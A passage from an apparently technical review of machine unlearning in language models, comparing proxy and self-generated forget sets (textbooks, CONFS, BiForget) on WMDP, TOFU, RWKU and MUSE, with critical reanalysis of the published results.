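Here $S_f$ is the percentage change in accuracy on the questions to forget, and $S_r$ is the average percentage change on three tests of general ability: GSM8K (arithmetic word problems), TriviaQA (trivia) and MMLU. For example, RR on Llama 3 with the biology textbooks lowered accuracy on the WMDP questions from 71.0 to 37.7 percent, so $S_f$ is −46.9. GSM8K rose from 75.3 to 75.9, TriviaQA fell from 51.1 to 49.0, and MMLU fell from 63.8 to 58.1. These are changes of +0.8, −4.1 and −8.9 percent, so $S_r$ is −4.1. The utility is therefore 23.45 − 2.05, or 21.4.

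The highest sensible utility depends on the model's starting accuracy. If accuracy dropped to chance and the model lost nothing else, Llama 3 would score 32.4 on biology, but Mistral would score only 19.9 on cybersecurity, where it starts at 41.5 percent. Utilities can therefore be compared within a row of the table below, but not between rows. Utility also rises when accuracy falls below chance, which is no improvement.

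The researchers tried many settings for every combination and reported the average of the three with the highest utility. They needed the benchmark's questions to do this. Someone who has only the name of a subject can generate the textbooks but has no comparable way to tune the unlearning.

### No proxy wins everywhere

| Subject, model and method | Expert | Textbooks | Prompted facts | Filtered | Contest write-ups |
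|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral, RMU | 24.5 | 22.4 | 13.7 | 21.0 | none |
| Biology, Mistral, RR | 29.4 | 21.5 | 19.2 | 11.1 | none |
| Biology, Mistral, ELM | 18.8 | 13.5 | 8.4 | 14.9 | none |
| Biology, Llama 3, RMU | 28.4 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 4.9 | none |
| Biology, Llama 3, RR | 26.3 | 21.4 | 2.8 | 22.9 | none |
| Security, Mistral, RMU | 19.7 | 19.5 | 22.1 | 10.5 | −1.4 |
| Security, Mistral, RR | 2.0 | 20.3 | 18.7 | 17.6 | 4.2 |
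| Security, Mistral, ELM | 13.9 | 14.7 | 9.1 | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| Security, Llama 3, RMU | 18.1 | 17.3 | 4.1 | −6.9 | 4.4 |
| Security, Llama 3, RR | 22.9 | 22.6 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 9.1 |

The table omits ELM on Llama 3, because the published utilities for it do not follow from the published accuracies.

On biology, the expert set performed best in all five rows, sometimes by a wide margin. With RMU on Llama 3, it reduced accuracy from 71.0 to 27.8 percent, while the textbooks reduced it to 49.2, the filtered papers to 56.7, and the prompted facts left it at 71.2. The expert set may have had an advantage because it includes papers that test questions were drawn from, although a paper can supply one question and have little to do with the rest.

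On cybersecurity, the expert set did best twice, the textbooks twice and the prompted facts once. The textbooks were never more than 2.7 points behind the best set, so they are a good choice if the builder cannot try several sets. But the paper's claim that textbooks consistently outperform the automatic alternatives is too strong, because they beat both the prompted facts and the filtered papers in only seven of the ten rows.

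Xu and colleagues later ran RMU on Llama 3 with the same four kinds of set. Seven of the eight WMDP accuracies are within 2.5 points of the earlier ones, and the prompted facts again failed on biology. The exception is the biology textbooks, which reduced accuracy to 33.0 percent, compared with 49.2 percent in the earlier results. However, they also reduced MMLU from 63.8 to 45.0 percent, while the expert set reduced it to 59.1. The textbooks can apparently remove most of the measured biology knowledge from Llama 3, but with a large loss of general knowledge.

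### Textbooks about Harry Potter against the novels

For Harry Potter, the builder has a choice between the novels and a proxy. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* compared excerpts from the novels with generated textbooks about the wizarding world, and with simpler textbooks that GPT-4o-mini wrote directly, without subdomains, audiences or bullet points. The test consisted of multiple-choice questions about the story. The published figures are internally consistent for these two combinations:

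| Model, method and forget text | Harry Potter questions | GSM8K | TriviaQA | MMLU | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 before unlearning | 75.6 | 75.3 | 51.1 | 63.8 | none |
| RMU, novels | 36.8 | 20.6 | 47.3 | 50.0 | 8.7 |
| RMU, simpler textbooks | 36.5 | 74.4 | 50.4 | 50.4 | 21.9 |
| RMU, full textbooks | 26.2 | 73.3 | 51.0 | 61.1 | 31.5 |
| Mistral before unlearning | 71.7 | 50.2 | 56.8 | 59.6 | none |
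| ELM, novels | 53.9 | 47.6 | 50.2 | 52.9 | 7.8 |
| ELM, simpler textbooks | 43.0 | 44.2 | 58.5 | 55.0 | 17.2 |
| ELM, full textbooks | 36.0 | 44.0 | 58.4 | 58.1 | 22.9 |

The textbooks removed more knowledge of the story in both cases and usually did less damage. With RMU, the novels also removed most of Llama 3's ability to do arithmetic. One likely reason for the difference is that a page of a novel is mostly ordinary storytelling, while a textbook about wizards mentions something specific to Harry Potter in almost every sentence. A textbook also resembles the wikis and reviews that were probably the source of much of Llama 3's knowledge of the story.

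Xu and colleagues got the opposite result with a model from MUSE that had trained directly on the novels. They used NPO with a constraint that kept the unlearned model close to the target model on other text. Unlearning with either the novels or the textbooks reduced the knowledge score from 59.4 to about 12, but the score on the material to keep fell from 66.9 to 14.5 with the novels and to 9.3 with the textbooks. The novels also gave better results under gradient ascent with the same constraint. Both NPO results are poor compared with a retrained model, which has a knowledge score of 28.9 and scores 74.5 on the material to keep. The two studies would be consistent if the best forget text is the kind the model learned from, in which case a proxy has no advantage for a model trained on the novels themselves.

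### Damage to arithmetic and neighboring subjects

The contest write-ups did badly mainly because unlearning with them severely damaged arithmetic. After RMU, Mistral's score on GSM8K fell from 50.2 to 4.5 percent and Llama 3's from 75.3 to 1.8 percent. After RR, the scores were 21.9 and 6.7 percent. Cybersecurity accuracy fell to near chance in all four cases, so a test of forgetting alone would have missed the damage.

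MMLU, which tests general knowledge, also showed little sign of the damage. Mistral still scored 59.7 percent on it after RMU with the write-ups, about the same as before. A model only has to choose a letter to answer an MMLU question, but it has to write out several steps of calculation to solve a GSM8K problem. Contest write-ups are full of numbers, code and step-by-step solutions, so unlearning them may have suppressed this kind of writing as well as hacking ability. WikiText could not have protected this kind of writing because it contains little of it.

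The problem also occurred with a corpus selected by experts. WMDP's cybersecurity corpus, which comes from a code-hosting site, lowered Mistral's GSM8K score to 3.7 percent with RR, which explains its utility of 2.0 in the table. With RMU, the same corpus left the score at 48.2 percent. The damage thus depends on the combination of text, method and model, and a builder can find it only by testing skills unrelated to the subject. Adding some harmless code and worked arithmetic to the retain set would be a sensible precaution, though neither study tested it.

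Neighboring subjects are harder to judge. These are the scores on two MMLU exams after unlearning biosecurity with RR:

| Forget text | Llama 3: college biology | Llama 3: college medicine | Mistral: college biology | Mistral: college medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 74.3 | 63.0 | 72.9 | 57.8 |
| Expert | 57.6 | 43.0 | 69.7 | 56.8 |
| Textbooks | 73.4 | 59.9 | 56.7 | 46.8 |
| Prompted facts | 74.8 | 62.4 | 67.8 | 57.8 |
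| Filtered | 29.4 | 27.6 | 25.0 | 22.5 |

The filtered papers reduced both models to about chance on both exams, as expected from a forget set about biology in general. On Llama 3, the textbooks preserved ordinary biology much better than the expert set did, partly because they removed less of the target, leaving 37.7 percent accuracy on the WMDP questions against 29.2 for the expert set. On Mistral, the expert set removed more of the target and also preserved more ordinary biology.

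For cybersecurity, scores on the most closely related exam fell with almost every proxy. RR with the textbooks lowered Llama 3's computer security score from 77.0 to 35.0 percent, while its college computer science score only fell from 50.0 to 47.7. Whether the drop in computer security counts as damage depends on what the model is for. The exam covers knowledge that defenders need, so a company that sells the model to system administrators would object to the drop, while a company that sells a homework tutor might not.

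### Diversity and relevance are poor guides

The textbook researchers thought that the three-stage process helped because it made the text more varied. To test this, they removed the stages one at a time and measured variety with Self-BLEU, which is high when the texts in a set share many phrases. For biosecurity, Self-BLEU was 0.758 with all stages in place and 0.930 when GPT-4o-mini wrote the chapters directly, and the average utility over both models and all three methods fell from 17.8 to 14.2. Average utility fell from 28.1 to 21.7 for Harry Potter, but only from 17.3 to 16.9 for cybersecurity.

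The biosecurity average favors the full process, but the results differ by method. With RMU, the simplest textbooks did better than the full ones, scoring 26.8 against 22.4 on Mistral and 20.3 against 15.5 on Llama 3. Three quarters of the overall gap comes from RR on Llama 3 alone, where utility was 21.4 with the full textbooks and 5.0 with the simplest. The extra stages are therefore worth having with RR but may be wasted effort with RMU.

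Relevance does not predict unlearning success any better. The researchers had two large language models compare pairs of texts and choose the one more relevant to the subject. For biosecurity, both models preferred the textbooks to the expert papers, yet the expert papers led to better unlearning in every row of the table. Xu and colleagues measured relevance as the distance between a set's embeddings and those of the subject's name. The expert biology set was no closer (44.4) than the prompted facts (44.1), and it was the least diverse of all the sets. Yet RMU on Llama 3 removed nearly all the measurable knowledge with the expert set and none with the prompted facts. They calculated these distances in a two-dimensional projection that does not preserve distances well, so small differences mean little, but the mismatch with the unlearning results is too large for this distortion to explain.

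The only reliable way to compare candidate proxy corpora is to do a short unlearning run with each one. Reading the corpora or computing their diversity is not enough to choose between them.

### The coreset effect

Such runs need little text. In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that unlearning with a random 5 percent of a forget set could give about the same result as using the full set. A subset with this property is called a coreset. The table shows Zephyr 7B's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions and on MMLU, with results for random subsets averaged over five draws.

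| Forget text | RMU: biology | RMU: MMLU | NPO: biology | NPO: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 64.7 | 58.5 | 64.7 | 58.5 |
| Full set | 30.5 | 57.5 | 25.9 | 52.2 |
| Random 10 percent | 27.6 | 56.7 | 25.5 | 50.7 |
| Random 5 percent | 28.0 | 56.7 | 27.5 | 54.1 |

The effect also appeared on WMDP's cybersecurity questions and on both MUSE collections. Choosing the subset at random worked about as well as three more elaborate methods, such as taking the passages that the model had memorized best.

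RMU normally goes through the forget set once, but it needed more than 70 passes over a 1 percent subset to reach a similar result. Seventy passes over 1 percent equal 0.7 of a pass over the full set, so the model processed nearly as much text as usual. A small subset therefore reduces the text that must be collected but saves little computation. Pal and colleagues point out that the original RMU run already used only the first 600 of the roughly 25,000 articles that WMDP supplies. The RMU runs in the textbook study took at most 100 steps of four examples, so they used no more than 400 of the 20,000 sentences. That may be why variety across the whole set made no difference to RMU.

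To find out which parts of the text caused the forgetting, Pal and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 mark the words most closely tied to biosecurity. They kept only these words, in their original order, and ran RMU on the resulting lists for 300 passes. The lists produced most, but not all, of the forgetting that the full passages produced. When asked to continue a biology passage, the unlearned models produced gibberish in every case.

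A twentieth of the corpus cannot contain the answers to most of the test questions, and a list of terms states hardly any facts. Unlearning disrupted the model's handling of the subject's vocabulary, so it failed even questions about facts that were absent from its forget set. This supports the assumption behind proxy corpora, and it also explains why the model loses introductory virology along with the dangerous kind, since both use the same words. It may also explain why the prompted facts failed, if general statements about biosecurity contain few of the technical terms in the questions, but nobody has tested that.

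Pal and colleagues suspect that the passages in these benchmarks overlap so much that the tasks are easier than real ones. That seems right for a subject with a shared vocabulary. Using 5 percent of the forget set may not be enough when it contains unrelated facts about different people, because unlearning one passage would not help remove the others.

Models unlearned on the small and the full sets were similar in other ways. When the researchers averaged the weights of one model of each kind in various proportions, the resulting models forgot roughly as well as either original, which suggests that training had led both to the same region of parameter space. An attack that searches for a prompt to recover the knowledge raised biology accuracy from 30.5 to 52.3 percent after RMU on the full set, and from 28.0 to 48.7 percent after RMU on 5 percent of it.

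Models unlearned on small subsets and models unlearned on the full corpus differed in how they responded to further training. Pal and colleagues fine-tuned models unlearned with NPO on up to 600 unrelated examples, either arithmetic problems or news articles. All of the models recovered some of the lost knowledge. In some cases, such as when models that had unlearned biology were trained on arithmetic problems, those unlearned on small subsets recovered it faster. A small proxy is good enough for trying out settings. The full corpus is safer for a model that customers will fine-tune, though it doesn't give strong protection.

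### Guarantees with surrogate data

None of these experiments can prove that a model has forgotten anything. Certified unlearning aims to prove forgetting by adding random noise to the parameters and requiring that the resulting model be nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without the data. For any set of possible models, the probabilities that unlearning and retraining produce a model in that set may differ by at most a factor of $e^{\epsilon}$, plus a small allowance $\delta$.

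Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data*, proved a guarantee of this kind for a developer who has lost the original training set and uses a surrogate dataset instead. The developer still has the samples to forget. The surrogate stands in for the rest of the data, which the method needs in order to estimate how the loss curves around the current parameters $w^*$. With $n$ training samples, of which $m$ are to be forgotten, the update is

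$$\hat{w} = w^* + \frac{m}{n-m}\,\hat{H}^{-1}\, g_u, \qquad \hat{H} = \frac{n H_s - m H_u}{n-m}$$

where $g_u$ is the gradient of the loss on the samples to forget, and $H_s$ and $H_u$ are the matrices of second derivatives on the surrogate and on those samples. The step moves the parameters approximately to where retraining would have put them.

The theorem bounds the remaining error. If the surrogate is as large as the original dataset and $r = m/n$ is the share to forget, the bound simplifies to

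$$\Delta = \frac{2\gamma L r^2}{\alpha^3} + \lVert g_u \rVert\,\frac{2 r \beta\, \mathrm{TV}}{(\alpha - r\beta)^2}$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the smallest and largest curvature of the loss, $L$ limits its slope, and $\gamma$ limits how fast the curvature changes. TV is the total variation distance between the two data distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The noise must have a standard deviation of $\sigma = (\Delta/\epsilon)\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}$.

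Suppose $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 2$, $r = 0.1$ and the gradient has length 1. The second term is then 0.625 times TV. With $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, the noise from this term is 0.30 for a good surrogate with a TV of 0.1, and 1.51 for a poor one with a TV of 0.5. A worse surrogate can have the same guarantee, but it needs more noise, which makes the model less accurate.

Basaran and colleagues tested the method on artificial data and on image classification, mostly with linear models. With the closest surrogate for the CIFAR-10 image collection, the unlearned model classified 77.2 percent of the test images correctly, compared with 76.9 percent for the retrained model. The developer cannot measure TV without the original data, so the researchers estimated it from the trained model and the surrogate. In practice, the certificate's reliability therefore depends on the accuracy of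 that estimate.

The theorem does not cover language models because it assumes a strongly convex loss, which curves upward in every direction and has a single lowest point. The loss of a deep network is not strongly convex. The matrix of second derivatives for a seven-billion-parameter model would also have about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries, making it too large to store or invert. Finally, the update starts from $g_u$, the gradient on the exact samples to forget, which a builder with only a proxy corpus cannot compute.

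## Drawing the forget set out of the model itself

A woman who asks a company to remove her from its chatbot can list the facts of her life, but she can't tell which of them the model has learned. A forget set made from her list may therefore omit facts that the model has learned or include facts that it never learned. *Confess What You Know* calls this mismatch forget-set misalignment, and it calls the first error under-unlearning and the second out-of-knowledge unlearning. One remedy is to prompt the target model about the subject and build the forget set from its answers.

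### The cost of each error

To measure the two errors, the researchers chose 20 of TOFU's invented authors as the people to forget. For each author, they sorted 15 of the 20 question-answer pairs into three groups of five:

- Known and requested: the model learned these facts, and the request includes them.
- Known but omitted: the model learned these facts, but the request leaves them out.
- Requested but never learned: the request includes these facts, but the model never saw them.

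They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the two known groups and on all the pairs about the other 180 authors. Then they ran gradient ascent twice, first on the known requested facts alone and then with the never-learned facts added. The table shows the average probability of the right answer after 60 steps.

| Forget set | Requested facts | Omitted facts, same people | Facts about other authors |
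|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Known requested facts only | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Never-learned facts added | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.41 |

In the first run, the model lost the omitted facts hardly more than it lost facts about people outside the request. Almost all of the loss came from the model getting worse at answering in general. A builder who uses gradient ascent on question-answer pairs therefore can't assume that unlearning five facts about a person will also remove the other five.

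Adding the never-learned facts barely changed the probability of the requested answers, but it cut the probability of answers about other authors from 0.66 to 0.41. Stronger unlearning does not fully explain this drop. After 36 steps, the requested answers had a similar probability in both runs (0.44 and 0.41), but the answers about other authors were at 0.75 without the added facts and 0.49 with them.

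The first-order gradient rule may explain this, because the gradients of the never-learned facts overlapped far more with those of the retained facts than the gradients of the known facts did. With no specific memory to remove, the update probably weakens the model's general ability to write this kind of answer. Gradient ascent also pushes harder on improbable tokens, and an answer the model never learned is improbable from the start. NPO may not avoid the problem, because its gradient fades only as an answer falls below its original probability, so it starts at full strength even for a never-learned answer.

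This experiment used one method with no retain training, and the paper reports no repeat runs. Retain training would presumably reduce the damage to other authors, but it would not add the omitted facts to the forget set.

### From a name to a set of questions

The paper's procedure, CONFS (short for "confession to forget set"), starts with nothing but a name. For Tessa Orlund, it might run as follows:

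1. **Elicit claims.** The target model receives the name and an instruction to recall everything it remembers about the person. It answers five times, since one answer may contain facts that another lacks. Suppose one claim is "Tessa Orlund is a marine biologist with a laboratory on Hask."
2. **Split the claims.** GPT-4o turns each claim into triplets of a subject, a relation and an object, and splits any object that combines several facts. This claim yields (Tessa Orlund, occupation, marine biologist) and (Tessa Orlund, laboratory, laboratory on Hask).
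3. **Probe further.** GPT-4o looks for objects with another attribute worth asking about, such as the year the laboratory moved. The target model supplies a value or answers that it is unknown. If it answers "1987", the triplet gains that year.
4. **Write questions.** GPT-4o writes one question for each simple triplet and two for each extended one, so that both "laboratory on Hask" and "1987" are the answer to something.
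5. **Drop inconsistent answers.** The target model answers each question five more times. A smaller model estimates the probability that each new answer contradicts the original, and the pair stays in the forget set if the average is below 0.7.

The procedure takes about four minutes per person on one GPU. The last step is lenient. It keeps a pair even when three of the five answers flatly contradict the original and two agree with it, which gives an average of about 0.6. A "known" answer is therefore one the model gives fairly often, but not necessarily always.

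GPT-4o only restructures what the target model has written, but using it means sending claims about a private person to an outside company. Running a small open-weight model instead avoids this. Replacing GPT-4o with Qwen2.5 7B or Llama 3.1 8B lowered the F1 score, which combines the recall and precision described below, only from 0.40 to 0.38 or 0.37.

### What CONFS recovers

The researchers compared the resulting forget set with TOFU's 400 original pairs about the same 20 authors. Recall is the share of the original facts that the new set contains, and precision is the share of the new set that matches an original fact. They ran the same comparison for two simpler data-blind sets. The free-recall set came from a single prompt for as many question-answer pairs as possible. The RWKU-style set had 200 pairs per person, with broad questions such as "Can you summarize Jaime Vasquez's writing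 style?"

| Forget set | Pairs | Recall | Precision | Share of unknown facts | Rise in loss on other authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free recall | 392 | 18% | 9% | 91% | 3.53 |
| RWKU style | 4,000 | 16% | 26% | 68% | 0.31 |
| CONFS | 300 | 38% | 43% | 54% | 0.11 |

The loss in the last column starts at 0.45. Damage to other authors rises with the share of unknown facts, as expected from the controlled experiment. The precision figures imply unknown shares of 74 percent for the RWKU-style set and 57 percent for CONFS, while the published shares are 68 and 54 percent. Small differences between such shares therefore mean little.

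The consistency check improved CONFS more than the further probing did. Probing raised recall from 35 to 38 percent and enlarged the set from 634 to 757 pairs. The check then cut the set to 300 pairs and raised precision from 23 to 43 percent without lowering recall.

Even so, CONFS missed most of the original facts. The paper attributes part of the gap to strict scoring, because an original answer that combines several facts earns no credit when CONFS spreads them over several questions. In more than half of the missed cases, at least one of the component facts was in the set. But the paper's two examples also show that some facts changed. In TOFU, one author was born in Dhaka, while the CONFS question asks in which city he "is located". Another author's birthplace, Tehran, became his place of residence.

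The next table shows the probability of the right answer after unlearning with each set, averaged over three runs.

| Forget set | Gradient ascent: target authors | Gradient ascent: other authors | NPO: target authors | NPO: other authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Original TOFU pairs | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Free recall | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
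| RWKU style | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| CONFS | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.68 |

CONFS was the only set that damaged the targets much more than the other authors. It was even more selective than the original pairs, which is surprising because it contains fewer than half of the true facts. TOFU's answers are full sentences, while those from CONFS are mostly a word or two, so more of the CONFS loss falls on the facts. Short answers can't be the whole explanation, because the free-recall set also has them and did badly. The original set was also a third larger, which may have meant more training. The paper treats the original pairs as the gold standard, but unlearning with them damaged the other authors almost as much as the targets, so coming close to that standard is not much of an achievement.

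With rejection tuning, the choice of forget set hardly mattered. Whichever set the model had trained on, its answers about the other authors shared almost no words with the correct ones, presumably because it refused nearly every question.

The advantage of CONFS also nearly disappeared on real people. The researchers tested it on the first ten celebrities in RWKU, where the model's ROUGE-L score on questions about the target was 0.521 before unlearning. Gradient ascent lowered the score to 0.065 with RWKU's own forget set and 0.060 with CONFS, and NPO lowered it to 0.080 with both. The researchers write that CONFS consistently outperforms the benchmark's set, but with these two methods no forgetting score differed by more than 0.005. Only rejection tuning clearly benefited, scoring 0.525 with RWKU's set and 0.368 with CONFS. Perhaps a model's unfiltered statements about a celebrity are accurate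 enough that checking them adds little.

### Biographies written by the target model

RWKU supplies the names of 200 famous people but no forget set, so Jin and colleagues had the target model write one. They told the model that it knew each person very well, asked it for a short biography, and used many such biographies as the forget set. For rejection tuning, they had the model write questions about each person instead.

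The test has 13,131 prompts about the 200 people, including blanks to fill in, direct questions and attempts to trick the model into answering. The researchers kept only prompts that Llama 3 8B could answer correctly before unlearning. Another 11,379 prompts cover neighboring facts. After unlearning Stephen King, a model should be unable to name the author of *The Shining* but still able to name the actor who played Jack Torrance in the film.

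They also compared the self-written biographies with text from Wikipedia. These are the ROUGE-L scores, in percent, after gradient ascent on all of the model's parameters:

| Model and forget text | Facts about the target | Neighboring facts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B before unlearning | 79.6 | 90.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, Wikipedia | 41.4 | 68.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, self-written | 41.9 | 79.0 |
| Phi-3 Mini before unlearning | 51.8 | 58.3 |
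| Phi-3 Mini, Wikipedia | 42.2 | 54.6 |
| Phi-3 Mini, self-written | 21.6 | 50.2 |

On Llama 3, the Wikipedia text and the model's own text removed about the same amount of target knowledge, but the model's own text did about half as much damage to neighboring facts. On Phi-3, the model's own text removed three times as much but did more than twice as much damage. Jin and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia covers more about each person but also brings in irrelevant material, while the model's own text is closer to what it has memorized. The comparison isn't exact, because the Wikipedia runs used four passes over the text instead of three and the researchers tuned the learning rates separately.

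Unlearning on the model's self-written text did little to remove traces of the original wording. It raised Llama 3's loss on passages about the targets only from 227 to 259, while unlearning on Wikipedia raised it to 1,641. Some of that larger rise was general damage, since the loss on unrelated passages also rose from 230 to 766. A model's own account of a subject is therefore a reasonable forget set for stopping it from answering questions, but a poor one for data-level unlearning.

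Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2026), in *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, drew their forget set from the target model's answers to RWKU's questions. They had GPT-4 pick out the names and concepts in those answers that best describe each person, and kept 50 per person after a manual check. They then rewarded the model for answers that mentioned none of them. The forget set is therefore a list of forbidden terms, and a model can avoid them all while still describing the person in other words.

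In *Reveal and Release*, Xie, Teng and colleagues (2025) object that RWKU's fixed prompts capture only a narrow part of a model's knowledge. They search automatically for prompts whose output is relevant to the target and different from the text already collected. In a test on toxic language, their method, using self-generated text, reduced the share of toxic continuations to difficult prompts from 37 to 5 percent. An older method using external text reduced it to 9 percent and damaged the model's general language ability more. But the new method adds training on retain data, so its advantage may not come from the forget set.

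### Whole subjects with BiForget

Xu and colleagues extended the idea from people to whole subjects. Their system, BiForget, rewords individual statements for instance-level requests, but when a request names a domain, it first has the target model list important points, such as the characters and places in Harry Potter. It then uses fixed prompt templates to ask the model about each point, at several levels of randomness, and keeps the answers that are on the subject. The stopping rule is the same as for single statements. A further stage uses adversarial prompts to bring out knowledge that ordinary questions may miss.

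The paper offers a mathematical argument for generating the text with the target model instead of a stronger one. Let $g_f$ be the average gradient on the true data to forget, which have distribution $p_f$, and $g(q)$ the average gradient on generated text with distribution $q$. If similar texts have similar gradients, then

$$\lVert g(q) - g_f \rVert \le L\, W_1(q, p_f)$$

where $L$ limits how fast the gradient changes from one text to another, and $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that text would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Xu and colleagues then argue that the target model's text is closer to $p_f$ than another model's would be, so its gradient must be closer too. The premise is plausible, but they assume it without proof. The conclusion doesn't follow from it either, because the inequality only sets a ceiling on the error. If the ceilings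 are 2 for the target model and 3 for another generator, the actual errors could still be 1.9 and 0.5.

Xu and colleagues also had three models generate Harry Potter text, and the target model's output was the most relevant by their measure. They did not compare how well the three sets worked for unlearning, which relevance predicts poorly, as the results with the biosecurity corpora showed.

The unlearning results are better evidence. In tests on the MUSE model trained on the novels, BiForget used about half as much text as the novels and a fifth as much as the textbooks GPT-4o-mini wrote. The table shows results for OBLIVIATE and for two methods that constrain the model to stay close to its original behavior.

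| Forget text | Gradient ascent: knowledge | Gradient ascent: material to keep | NPO: knowledge | NPO: material to keep | OBLIVIATE: knowledge | OBLIVIATE: material to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels | 10.1 | 12.0 | 12.4 | 14.5 | 0.0 | 9.1 |
| Textbooks | 15.3 | 9.2 | 12.5 | 9.3 | 0.0 | 5.6 |
| BiForget | 14.8 | 20.7 | 12.8 | 20.8 | 0.0 | 15.6 |

BiForget best preserved the material to keep with all three methods. With NPO, it also removed about the same amount of knowledge, so gentler unlearning doesn't explain the gain. The model's own text about the story made a better forget set than the novels it had learned the story from. None of these models comes close to the retrained one, which scores 74.5 on the material to keep.

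On WMDP, Xu and colleagues compared BiForget with the expert corpora, using Llama 3 8B:

| Method and forget text | Biology questions | Cybersecurity questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 71.1 | 47.2 | 63.8 |
| RMU, expert | 28.4 | 26.3 | 59.1 |
| RMU, BiForget | 26.5 | 28.6 | 62.7 |
| ELM, expert | 32.2 | 27.1 | 61.6 |
| ELM, BiForget | 29.3 | 33.9 | 57.3 |
| OBLIVIATE, expert | 32.1 | 25.7 | 61.7 |
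| OBLIVIATE, BiForget | 24.4 | 26.5 | 61.0 |

With every unlearning method, BiForget did better than the expert corpus on biology but worse on cybersecurity. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's weaker knowledge of cybersecurity, where it answered only 47 percent of the questions correctly before unlearning. A model that knows little about a subject writes vague or wrong text about it, which makes a poor forget set. Such a model also has less knowledge to remove, but a builder who needs to remove it should add outside sources.

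### Knowledge that the model doesn't mention

The most serious objection to self-generated forget sets is that a model may answer a specific question correctly but omit that fact when asked for everything it knows. CONFS prompts the model for everything five times and follows up on the answers, yet it recovered only 38 percent of facts that the model could recite almost perfectly when asked TOFU's own questions.

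*Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* shows how much such gaps can weaken unlearning. The researchers had a Llama 2 model write 20 question-answer pairs about each TOFU author and kept only pairs the model repeatedly judged correct. After NPO with retain training, the average probability of the true answers was 0.51, compared with 0.03 when the forget set was the 20 original pairs. The self-generated set also damaged other knowledge more.

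Replacing some of the self-generated pairs with original ones improved forgetting with most methods and left the model about as useful as before. Adding more self-generated pairs also improved forgetting, but it damaged the model with most methods. A larger set helps only to the extent that it covers more of the knowledge stored in the model.

TOFU may exaggerate the problem. Its models learned each fact from a single question and answer, and may produce it only in response to that question. A fact that appears in hundreds of training documents should be easier to elicit, as the results for celebrities suggest. Facts about private people are harder to elicit, since they may appear only once or twice.

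More specific prompts can recover much of what a general one misses. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) compares ordinary extraction with prompting the model one relation at a time to complete triplets such as ("Harry Potter", "defeat", –). The relation-by-relation prompts captured nearly 90 percent of the target's triplets. Unlearning with either set removed the target completely by the paper's measures, but the fuller set did less harm to other knowledge. Whoever builds the set has to know the relations in advance, which is easier for a person's life (birth, family, education, work) than for an open-ended subject.

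A person who requests unlearning can also supply a list of facts. The builder can turn each fact into a question and drop those the target model answers incorrectly. This finds facts that the model would not have generated unprompted, and it keeps facts the model never learned out of the forget set. None of these studies tested combining a requester's list with the model's own claims, but the two should complement each other, since the model may also have learned facts that the requester forgot to list.

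Even a list of everything about the target can leave a fact recoverable from other facts. If unlearning removes the fact that Orlund moved in 1987 but leaves the facts that the laboratory opened in 1979 and moved eight years later, the date can still be derived. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) maps the facts that support such chains of reasoning and chooses a small set whose removal breaks every chain. It includes only facts for which the model's confidence is high enough, for the same reason that CONFS checks for consistency.

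### Errors that the model repeats

A self-generated forget set also contains false statements. In Jin and colleagues' examples, one biography of Stephen King written by the model dates the novel *Carrie* to 1973, and a generated question dates it to 1977, though the book was published in 1974. A wrong date in the question probably does little harm in rejection tuning, because the model only learns to refuse. Gradient ascent on the biography lowers the probability of 1973 but may not change the probability of 1974.

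A consistency check should catch many errors like these, since the model gives a different date each time, but it will miss any error that the model repeats. *Confess What You Know* deliberately keeps repeated errors in the forget set because the model would still output them to users. This makes sense for a privacy request, since someone whom a chatbot regularly describes as a convicted fraudster wants the claim gone whether or not it is true. It makes less sense for data-level unlearning, because the error may not come from any of the documents to be forgotten.

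The paper uses two definitions of knowledge. When it builds the forget set, it counts a fact as known if the model states it consistently. When it reports that 54 percent of the CONFS facts are unknown, it counts as known only what the model learned from TOFU. Many of those unknown facts are presumably errors that the model states consistently, so they are known by the first definition. They also seem to do less harm than random inventions. The gradients of the unknown facts and the retained facts had a similarity of 0.28 for CONFS and 0.84 for free recall, where 1 means that the two gradients point in the same direction.

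The model may infer some stable answers from the person's name alone. A model with no training data about a woman with a Taiwanese name may still answer every time that she was born in Taipei. Training against that answer would weaken a general association the model also uses for other people. The builder could ask the same question about a few invented people with similar names, and drop the question-answer pair if the answer stays the same.

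## Testing in one format what was unlearned in another

Users don't know which format a forget set had. After a model unlearns question-answer pairs about Tessa Orlund, users will still give it half-finished sentences, quizzes and requests to spell out a name. Format transfer is how far forgetting trained in one format shows up when someone tests the same fact in another.

To measure it, an evaluator unlearns some facts in one format, asks for them in several formats, and computes the relative drop in each:

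$$d = 1 - \frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the right answer. The evaluator then does the same for facts the model should keep. Suppose the probability falls by 60 percent on questions about Orlund and by 30 percent on blanks about her, while for other biologists it falls by 5 percent on questions and by 28 percent on blanks. Then the model has mostly become worse at filling in blanks and has hardly forgotten Orlund in that format.

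### Four ways to ask about Stephen King

Ye and colleagues built a benchmark called ORT around this comparison, with 200 famous people as targets. It uses four test formats:

- Questions, such as which pseudonym Stephen King has published under.
- Blanks, such as "Stephen Edwin King (born 1947) is an American ___".
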